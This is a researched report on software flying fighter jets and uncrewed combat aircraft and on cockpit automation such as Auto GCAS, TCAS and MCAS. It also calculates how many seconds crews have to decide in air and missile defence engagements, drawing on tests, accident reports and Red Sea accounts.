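Moving from the simulator to a real jet removed some of those advantages and raised a reliability problem. Pope and colleagues had found that running the same software on a different graphics processor could change who won a simulated fight. The outputs differed by only around 0.000001, but at 50 steps a second the differences grew until the aircraft were in different places. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimals, but real air and sensors introduce much larger errors.

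The test aircraft was the US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. Software first flew it in December 2022, over 12 flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought at long range and DARPA's software fought at close range, both against simulated opponents.

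In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. It started with defensive flying, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. The software had to behave better than Heron's, so developers trained and tested it to follow combat training rules, respect limits on where it could use weapons, and make sure it had a clear line of fire, according to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

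Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They watched its systems, switched between versions of the software and could disconnect it, though they never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Officials said the team sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). The opponent therefore faced different programs, which would make a single win rate hard to interpret even if one were public.

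The officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. They said the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives no results either. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a panel in December 2023 that in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant flights or simulations, and he qualified the claim heavily by tying it to the test's structure. The only published score of software against a human fighter pilot in these programmes still comes from the simulator. Kendall flew in the software-controlled jet in May 2024.

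Later flights tested software without perfect information. In April 2026, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat, and its software used the live readings to steer towards a real T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, so this was a real advance. But Lockheed Martin does not say how many attempts were made or indicate that the T-38 tried to escape, and flying into position behind a cooperative aircraft is much easier than beating Banger. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of flights in which the school tested stricter safety rules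 to keep software within limits that its users set. The X-62A is also due to receive a radar.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab tested software for long-range air combat in 2025. Centaur, a program from the defence company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June, with a pilot on board. On the third flight, its opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. Centaur tracked the other jet with data from the Gripen E's sensors, flew the manoeuvres, and then signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

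Accounts of that last step differ. According to Saab's press release, which Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025) reproduces, Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, it issued "fire commands" against the other Gripen. Both phrases may describe the same signal, and the difference had no consequences because the missile was simulated. With a real missile, the pilot would be free to refuse a cue, whereas a command could go either to the pilot or straight to the missile. Saab's wording is more specific and describes a human in the loop.

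Centaur flew the jet and also worked out when to shoot, a tactical judgement that the X-62A's software did not need to make for its intercepts. Neither company's claim is only about reaction speed. At these distances, a pilot could consider the cue to shoot for a few seconds without wasting much of the missile's flight time, unless the opponent was also about to fire.

### Missiles from aircraft with no pilot on board

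The US Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry some of their weapons and sensors. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, before either had fired a missile.

Turkey and Australia had already done so. The Turkish company Baykar claimed that its Kizilelma shot down an aerial target beyond visual range on 28 November 2025. On 8 December, Boeing's Australian-developed MQ-28A destroyed a flying drone with an American AIM-120 missile. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight*, which reports both shots, does not say who or what flew the aircraft during the attack, who chose the target or who gave the order to fire. It describes such aircraft in general as leaving the decision to release weapons to human operators.

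The Air Force has been more explicit about its own tests. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and worked out the course, and a person on the ground gave the order to fire. The software then released the missile, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*.

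The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*, quotes the Air Force as saying earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. These American shots tested the data link, the release and the aircraft's handling. In the Turkish and Australian tests, the missiles also hit their targets. None of the shots tested identification, because everyone involved knew beforehand what the target was.

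| Test | What flew the aircraft | Who chose the target | Who authorised the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Software, in a simulator | The organisers | Nobody; pointing the nose counted as firing |
| X-62A against an F-16, 2023 | Software, with two pilots on board | The test team | Practice combat, no live weapon |
| Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025 | Software, with a pilot on board | The test team | The pilot, on Centaur's cue (simulated missile) |
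| X-62A against a T-38, 2026 | Software | The test team | Intercept only, no weapon |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Software, under a human operator | The test team; software found and tracked it | The operator |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Semi-autonomous, under a human operator | The test team | The operator, under the Air Force's rule for all CCA |

### What remains for the person to decide

DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), which announced the July shot, gives the Air Force's rule that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." A human operator still decides whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator orders each shot and the software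 handles the steps that follow, which is how New Atlas describes the July test. But White's phrase would equally fit pre-authorisation, in which a human decides beforehand to let a machine act later under stated conditions. That would require little change to the aircraft's equipment, since the software already does everything before and after the order to fire.

As far as their own statements show, these programmes have delegated the flying to software but not yet the decision to fire. Delegating the flying has still changed that decision. A pilot who has found an opponent, followed it and manoeuvred behind it has had many chances to notice that something is wrong. An operator who receives a finished firing solution has to accept or refuse it, and can check it only with information from the software or another source.

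Kendall thought that even this arrangement would not last. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose", he said at the same panel, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and software needs a microsecond. That argument comes from dogfights, where tenths of a second matter, though even AlphaDogfight's software took 20 milliseconds for each command and owed much of its success to its aim. The argument fits the new aircraft poorly because the AIM-120 is a medium-range missile for targets beyond visual range, where an operator's reaction time is a small fraction of the missile's flight time. Identifying the target could take much longer, but a faster processor would help little with that.

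A shortage of attention seems a more likely reason to hand over the decision. FlightGlobal argues that uncrewed aircraft must lighten the load on already overburdened fighter crews, and says the use of weapons is one of the tasks these aircraft could take on. A pilot flying one jet and supervising several others might have enough time to decide on each shot separately, but not on all of them at once.

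## Cockpit systems that act when the pilot is too slow

Fighters and airliners carry safety systems that take over the controls, or instruct the pilot, when there is little time to think. Their mixed record shows how people and fast machines share control when nobody has to decide whom to attack. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighters out of dives and has saved at least 12 pilots. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots how to avoid another aircraft, but pilots in Europe follow its instructions correctly only about half the time. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

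### How Auto GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious after a hard turn. These accidents, known as controlled flight into terrain, account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Engineers first tried warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite the systems added over the years.

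Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by a team building open-source versions for other aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describe how it works:

1. **Predict.** From the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, the computer calculates the path it would follow if a recovery began now.
2. **Compare.** The computer looks up the height of the ground along that path in a stored terrain database.
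3. **Wait.** As long as the path clears the ground, the system does nothing except repeat the first two steps.
4. **Recover.** At the last instant, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

Fighters have enough thrust to rely on this one manoeuvre. Transport and light aircraft climb less well, so their versions also evaluate climbing turns to the left and right.

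### Why a faster machine can wait longer

Suppose a fighter is diving at 200 metres per second, at an angle γ of 30 degrees, and so losing 100 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull, about 4 g is left to bend the path upwards after gravity has taken its share. The aircraft therefore follows a curve with a radius of v²/4g, or about 1,020 metres. If the pull starts after a delay of τ seconds, the height lost before the aircraft is level is

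h = v · sin γ · τ + R(1 − cos γ) = 100τ + 137 metres

A warning that allows the pilot two seconds to respond has to sound at 337 metres. An automatic system that needs 0.2 seconds can wait until 157 metres, which leaves the pilot in control for another 1.8 seconds. (Both heights would be greater in practice, because the aircraft may have to roll upright first and the pull takes time to build up.)

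A pilot who meant to pull out at 250 metres would get a false alarm from the warning system, but the automatic system would not interfere. Its speed lets it wait until the pilot can no longer recover. A slower system would have to step in sooner, when it is harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate low dive.

### Limits on unwanted activations

According to the FAA VAIL Project, avoiding the ground is the system's third priority. The first is to do no harm, so the software switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings from the orientation sensors, rather than risk pulling the aircraft towards the ground. The second is not to interfere with normal flying, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

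*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a strict test for interference by requiring at least one control input to reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler pull would have been enough, the system acted too early. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, test crews in the 2010 project made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and engineers then adjusted the path predictions and height margins to reduce unnecessary interventions.

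The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Both pages are undated, so the difference may be one later rescue. The system almost certainly made the difference in at least some of these cases. One pilot, a student, lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was already recovering. Neither organisation gives the number of unwanted activations in service, so it is harder to judge how well the system meets its second priority.

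### TCAS and the five-second pilot

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates how long it will be until each one is at its closest. It first issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") to prompt the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. On most aircraft the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

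The system therefore times its first instruction for a pilot who starts to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g, according to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017). The paper's simulations allow 2.5 seconds and 0.35 g for later instructions. Five seconds is about 23 times the drone racers' 0.22 seconds, but an airline pilot may be busy with something else and has to understand the alert before taking over from the autopilot.

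In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine pilots' responses to 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least 8 seconds. By the industry's usual criteria, the aircraft had the required vertical speed after 8 seconds in 38 per cent of cases and were going the opposite way in 34 per cent, according to a summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

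Those criteria are too harsh. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds at 0.25 g to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so even the model pilot takes 8.1 seconds to comply. A pilot who is climbing when told to descend needs longer, and the aircraft may still be climbing after 8 seconds even though the pilot is responding correctly. When Michalski and Drozdowski allowed for this, correct responses rose to 55 per cent and opposite ones fell to 1 per cent. Nearly half of the pilots still did not respond as required. By this measure, compliance was no better after 12 seconds, at 54 per cent.

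### Why pilots ignore the instruction

American pilots do little better, even by a lenient standard. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first instruction was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if, within 15 seconds, the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet per minute in the right direction, about a quarter of what the system asks for. Pilots complied in only 56 per cent of encounters. Compliance fell to 29 per cent when the instruction meant reversing a climb or descent, and to 7 per cent when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. On such an approach, the pilot can often see the other aircraft, and obeying a "climb" instruction means abandoning the landing.

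Many of these refusals were probably reasonable. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51 per cent of American instructions came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) found that two-thirds of all instructions in Europe were to level off. These often arise when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards levels 1,000 feet apart, as controllers had planned. The software calculates that they will collide if they carry on, but both crews intend to level off.

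TCAS has the same problem as the early warning in the dive. It has to leave time for a slow response, so it gives instructions in situations that would have resolved themselves. This gives pilots good reason to doubt it, even on the rare occasions when it is right. In simulations of nearly four million dangerous encounters, Londner and Moss found that assuming an average response rate underestimates the collision risk, because pilots are less likely to comply in the encounters where complying helps most.

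TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, according to Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed*. Airbus's A380 and A350 can fly the avoidance manoeuvre without any action by the pilot. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus chose this partly because it was concerned that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly.

ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, replaces hand-written rules with tables that computers calculate in advance from models of how aircraft move and pilots respond. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. Of the systems tested, only the helicopter version of ACAS X consistently avoided the collision. The result is promising, but the simulation covers a single accident and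 cannot show how often crews would obey the system in service.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The best-known failure to follow TCAS happened at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet.

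| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the pilot begins to descend |
| 34 | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
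| 29 | | The controller repeats the order and gives the other aircraft's position on the wrong side |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The crews had enough time to avoid the collision. If both had obeyed TCAS after the assumed 5-second delay, one aircraft would have climbed about 740 feet and the other descended about 740 feet in the remaining 31 seconds, leaving them nearly 1,500 feet apart. The 757's pilot responded in about 2 seconds, but this did not help, because his TCAS instruction to descend depended on the other aircraft climbing.

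The Tupolev's crew noticed and discussed the alert. They had received two contradictory instructions within seven seconds and followed the one from the human controller. The BFU lists this as an immediate cause, together with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. It also found that international and national rules, and the instructions from manufacturers and airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers resting when traffic was light.

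Crews should not have to work out in half a minute whether TCAS or the controller has priority, because regulators can decide that beforehand. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL holds that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

### The 737 MAX and the immediate response

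On the 737 MAX, pilots had to correct an automatic system called MCAS. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The software worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, it moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds later, MCAS acted again. A high reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors was enough to trigger it.

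On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS activated again 5 seconds later. It activated more than 20 times over the last six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few activations. All 189 people on board died.

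On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees. The captain began to correct MCAS's first nose-down push about 3 seconds after it ended. After a second push, the crew used a pair of cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric controls they needed to reverse its effects. They had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the switches were back in their normal position about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

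In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this risk. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted push and take "immediate action" to correct it. It also assumed that if the push continued, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes using the cut-out switches. The guidance that the board quotes does not define "immediate" in seconds.

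Boeing had tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to work out what these simultaneous warnings had in common, which the simulator pilots did not have to do. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

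The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for all possible alerts on the 737 MAX and other airliners. The problem went beyond Boeing, since a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

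The accident pilots moved the controls quickly enough. The Lion Air crew repeatedly brought the aircraft's nose back up, but did not stop the software that kept pushing it down. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and tried several corrections before the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cut-out switches. They landed safely, so the fault was survivable. But the aircraft had been certified on the assumption that pilots would respond by reflex, when they first had to work out what was wrong and might not identify the fault.

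### Which of these conditions carry over to weapons

All three systems had narrow tasks, so a narrow task alone does not make an automatic system safe. They differed more in what they had to sense, what happened when they acted wrongly, and how easily the pilot could stop them.

| System | What it has to sense | Effect of a wrong action | How the pilot stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Its own motion, over ground mapped beforehand | Usually a spoiled manoeuvre | Overrides it |
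| TCAS | Other aircraft with transponders | Usually an unnecessary climb or descent | Ignores it |
| MCAS | The wing's angle to the air, from one sensor | The nose goes down, repeatedly | Trim switches pause it; cut-out switches stop it |

Some weapons have tasks nearly as narrow as Auto GCAS's. A ship's gun, for example, could fire only at objects coming straight towards it at the speed of a missile. Reliable sensing is harder for a weapon, because it has to tell friend from enemy, and the enemy has good reason to fool its sensors. Comparing two sensors would catch a broken one like the 737 MAX's, but it would not identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

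Auto GCAS is safe mostly because pulling up unnecessarily does little harm. The same is true of some other defensive actions, such as dodging, releasing decoys or sounding an alarm that sends people to shelter, but not of firing a weapon. An override is also less useful on a weapon, because a pilot can take back control during an unwanted pull-up but can't stop a shell that has already been fired.

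Acting at the last moment carries over better. If automatic aiming saves 4 seconds between the order and the first shot, the crew defending the ammunition depot against a drone has 4 more seconds to identify it. This works even if a person has to approve the shot. Waiting is risky, though, because a gun can miss. If the crew wants to leave 10 seconds for a second burst, the gun has to open fire when the drone is 1.5 kilometres away instead of 1 kilometre, which leaves 58 seconds instead of 68 to identify the drone and decide.

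The gun should not necessarily fire if the crew has not decided by then. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot does nothing because the alternative is almost certainly a crash. The depot crew may be looking at a lost light aircraft, which would do no damage if they held their fire. A gun with Auto GCAS's priorities would not fire when it could not verify the target, and its owners would have to accept that some attacks would get through.

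## How many seconds an engagement leaves for a decision

The depot crew's 58 to 68 seconds came from assumed distances. In a real engagement, the time for a decision depends on how far away the crew can detect the attacker, how fast it flies, how close they can let it come and how long their own equipment takes to respond. For warships, the Earth's curvature limits how early the crew can detect a low-flying missile.

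### How far a ship's radar can see

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2rh) away, where r is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which carries them a little further, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one-third larger than the real one. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar at height h₁ can first see a target at height h₂ is

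D = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar 25 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from 29.8 kilometres away. The electronic-warfare handbook reproduced in RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* makes the same correction, and its formula in feet and nautical miles gives almost the same distance. The radar could detect a missile flying at 100 metres from 61.8 kilometres away, so flying low cuts the warning by more than half.

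Detection often comes later than this, because the radar also needs a strong enough echo. Its detection distance grows only with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much signal the target reflects. The radar therefore detects a missile with one-hundredth of the cross-section at about a third of the distance. Reflections from the sea can also cancel the echo, but some layers of humid air trap radar waves near the surface and carry them beyond the usual horizon.

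### The last moment to fire

An interceptor takes time to reach its target, which keeps coming in the meantime. Let R be the nearest distance at which the crew can accept an interception, v the target's speed and vᵢ the interceptor's average speed. The interceptor needs R/vᵢ seconds to cover the distance R, and the target flies v·R/vᵢ in that time. The crew must therefore launch before the target comes closer than

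R(1 + v/vᵢ)

The crew cannot set R at zero, because debris from a missile that breaks up nearby can still hit the ship (Ousborne, *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, 1993).

The decision window is the time the target takes to fly from the detection distance D to this last launch point, less the time t that tracking and machinery need:

window = (D − R(1 + v/vᵢ)) / v − t

The table applies this to two missiles approaching the ship, using an average interceptor speed of 900 metres per second. It also includes a small drone that a crew on land detects at 800 metres and has to stop with gunfire before it comes within 100 metres. All three cases are illustrations with round numbers.

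| | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile | Small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 900 m/s | 40 m/s |
| Detection distance | 29.8 km | 29.8 km | 800 m |
| Nearest acceptable interception | 2 km | 2 km | 100 m |
| Target's flight between those distances | 92.7 s | 30.9 s | 17.5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 2.2 s | 2.2 s | Ignored (about 0.1 s) |
| Tracking and machinery | 10 s | 10 s | Ignored |
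| Left for the decision | About 80 s | About 19 s | 17.5 s |

The supersonic missile is three times as fast as the subsonic one but leaves the crew less than a quarter as much time to decide, because the equipment and the interceptor's flight take 12 seconds in both cases. The drone flies at less than a twentieth of the supersonic missile's speed but leaves slightly less time, because the crew detects it much later. The drone's 17.5 seconds overstates the time to decide, since it includes tracking the drone and aiming the gun. If those also took 10 seconds, the crew would have 7.5 seconds to decide.

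### How the examples compare with published figures

The formula for the last launch point agrees with a textbook example. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, consider a missile at Mach 1, the speed of sound, that a radar detects 56 kilometres away. After 10 seconds of system reaction time, the defender launches an interceptor that also flies at Mach 1. By then the attacker is 52.1 kilometres away, and the two meet at 26.1 kilometres, half that distance, as the formula predicts for equal speeds. If the attacker flies at Mach 3, they meet at only 11.3 kilometres. (The book misprints the attacker's distance at launch as 42.28 kilometres, but its figure in nautical miles converts to 45.3, which fits the formula.)

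In both examples the defender launches at the first opportunity. A crew willing to accept an interception at 2 kilometres could wait another 140 seconds against the Mach 1 missile and 36 seconds against the Mach 3 one. These windows are longer than those in the table because 56 kilometres is well beyond the horizon for a missile skimming the waves.

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), by engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who helped to design the US Navy's ship defences, puts the effective horizon for sea-skimming missiles at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) on some ships. A missile flying at half a nautical mile per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. The paper gives 15 seconds as a typical time for a manual decision, which leaves 5 seconds for everything else, and concludes that a person cannot approve each shot in this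 case. With the same interceptor, minimum distance and 10 seconds of system time as in the table, the formula leaves about 6 seconds for a decision, so the 19-second window is optimistic for these ships.

Engineers often allow very little time for judgement. The US National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) models a defence system that has 8 seconds to establish a firm track, identify the target and launch. That may be realistic when the object could only be a missile, but if it might be an aircraft whose pilot is lost, 8 seconds would barely be enough to radio the pilot.

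### Leaving time for a second shot

The examples so far assume that one interceptor is enough. If each shot has a probability p of stopping the missile, and the shots succeed or fail independently, M shots stop it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

The probability of stopping all N missiles in a raid is the probability of stopping one, raised to the power N. If each shot has a probability p = 0.8 of success, firing once at each missile stops all of a ten-missile raid only 11 per cent of the time. Two shots at each raise this to 66 per cent and three to 92 per cent. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs to be able to engage each missile three times, with the same weapon or different ones. These figures assume that the shots succeed or fail independently, which favours the defence, since jamming that defeats the first shot may defeat the others too.

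Allowing time for extra shots leaves the crew less time to decide whether to fire the first. Suppose the crew needs 5 seconds after each interception attempt to see whether it worked and fire again. The first attempt then has to happen early enough to leave time for the others.

| Shots, checking after each | 300 m/s missile | 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 s | 19 s |
| Two | 71 s | 4 s |
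| Three | 58 s | Impossible |

To get three shots at the faster missile, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor when the missile was 43 kilometres away, long before it came over the horizon. The crew could instead fire three interceptors 5 seconds apart without waiting to see the results. That would leave about 9 seconds for the decision but use up three interceptors even if the first one hit.

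### Ten drones and one reviewer

A person who has time to decide on one target may not have enough time when several arrive together. If one person takes 15 seconds to review each drone, ten drones take 150 seconds. In the 17.5-second window from the table, one person can review only one drone, so checking all ten would take ten people working in parallel. In the 68-second window at the ammunition depot, each person could review four drones, so three people would be enough.

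The time available for each decision depends on how the attackers arrive as well as how many there are. Boord and Hoffman distinguish a stream raid, in which missiles follow one another along the same path, from a simultaneous raid, in which they arrive at the same time, often from different directions. If the ten drones came in a stream 20 seconds apart, one reviewer could check each before the next appeared.

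Reviewers fall behind when the arrival rate multiplied by the review time exceeds the number of reviewers. If a drone arrives every 10 seconds and each takes 15 seconds to review, the product is 1.5, so one reviewer cannot keep up but two can. In five minutes, 30 drones arrive and a single reviewer clears 20, leaving ten in the queue. After ten minutes there are 20 in the queue, and it keeps growing for as long as the attack continues.

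Queues also form below that limit, because drones do not arrive at regular intervals. For one reviewer, random arrivals and a fixed review time s, the average wait before a review starts is

ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the arrival rate times the review time, or the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 15-second reviews, the waits are as follows.

| Average gap between drones | Reviewer's share of time busy | Average wait |
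|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 50% | 7.5 s |
| 20 s | 75% | 22.5 s |
| 16 s | 94% | 112.5 s |
| 10 s | Over capacity | Keeps growing |

If a reviewer is idle a quarter of the time, the average drone therefore waits longer than the 17.5-second window. These are long-run averages, and in a short attack the queue may not have time to get that long. But a team with just enough reviewers for the average rate will still review many drones too late.

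In practice, queues stop growing because drones reach their targets or people spend less time on each review. At the Avengers software's peak of 12,000 objects a week, checking each one for five minutes would keep six analysts busy day and night. A smaller team would have to hurry or leave some objects unchecked.

Targets can also have to wait for a weapon. Ousborne notes that many ships have few fire-control channels, which limits how many targets they can engage at once. He also notes that missile makers advertise ways to coordinate arrival times. Launchers usually fire one missile at a time. If a gun needs 5 seconds for each drone, it can deal with only three in 17.5 seconds, however quickly people approve the shots.

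### What crews reported from the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. They used drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The ballistic missiles arrive from high altitude at several times the speed of sound. Some of the few public accounts of decision times in combat come from the American destroyers that fought the Houthis.

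Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of USS Carney, said that against ballistic missiles the process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024). Task & Purpose reports that in that time the crew had to determine whether the missile was coming towards them, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether anyone was out on deck. Robertson also said the crew used responses planned in advance.

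Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, gave a similar figure on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. He could see ballistic missiles when they were one to two minutes away and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave the same decision time on the programme and said the missiles travelled at about 3,000 miles per hour (1,340 metres per second). The decision therefore took 8 to 25 per cent of the warning time.

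With one minute of warning and an interception at 2 kilometres, the formula would give Smith about 46 seconds, longer than the range of times he gave. A likely reason is that a ship's crew wants to stop a ballistic missile much further away. If the nearest acceptable interception were 20 kilometres, the window would fall to 13 seconds, which is within his range. That distance is a guess, so the match shows only that his figure is plausible. The officers were also speaking to journalists from experience, not from logged times, and Cooper and Smith may have taken their identical range from the same briefing.

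Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said in the same programme that a surveillance drone often appeared 5 or 10 minutes before an attack. This warning gave crews time to prepare, but they still had to judge each missile when it came.

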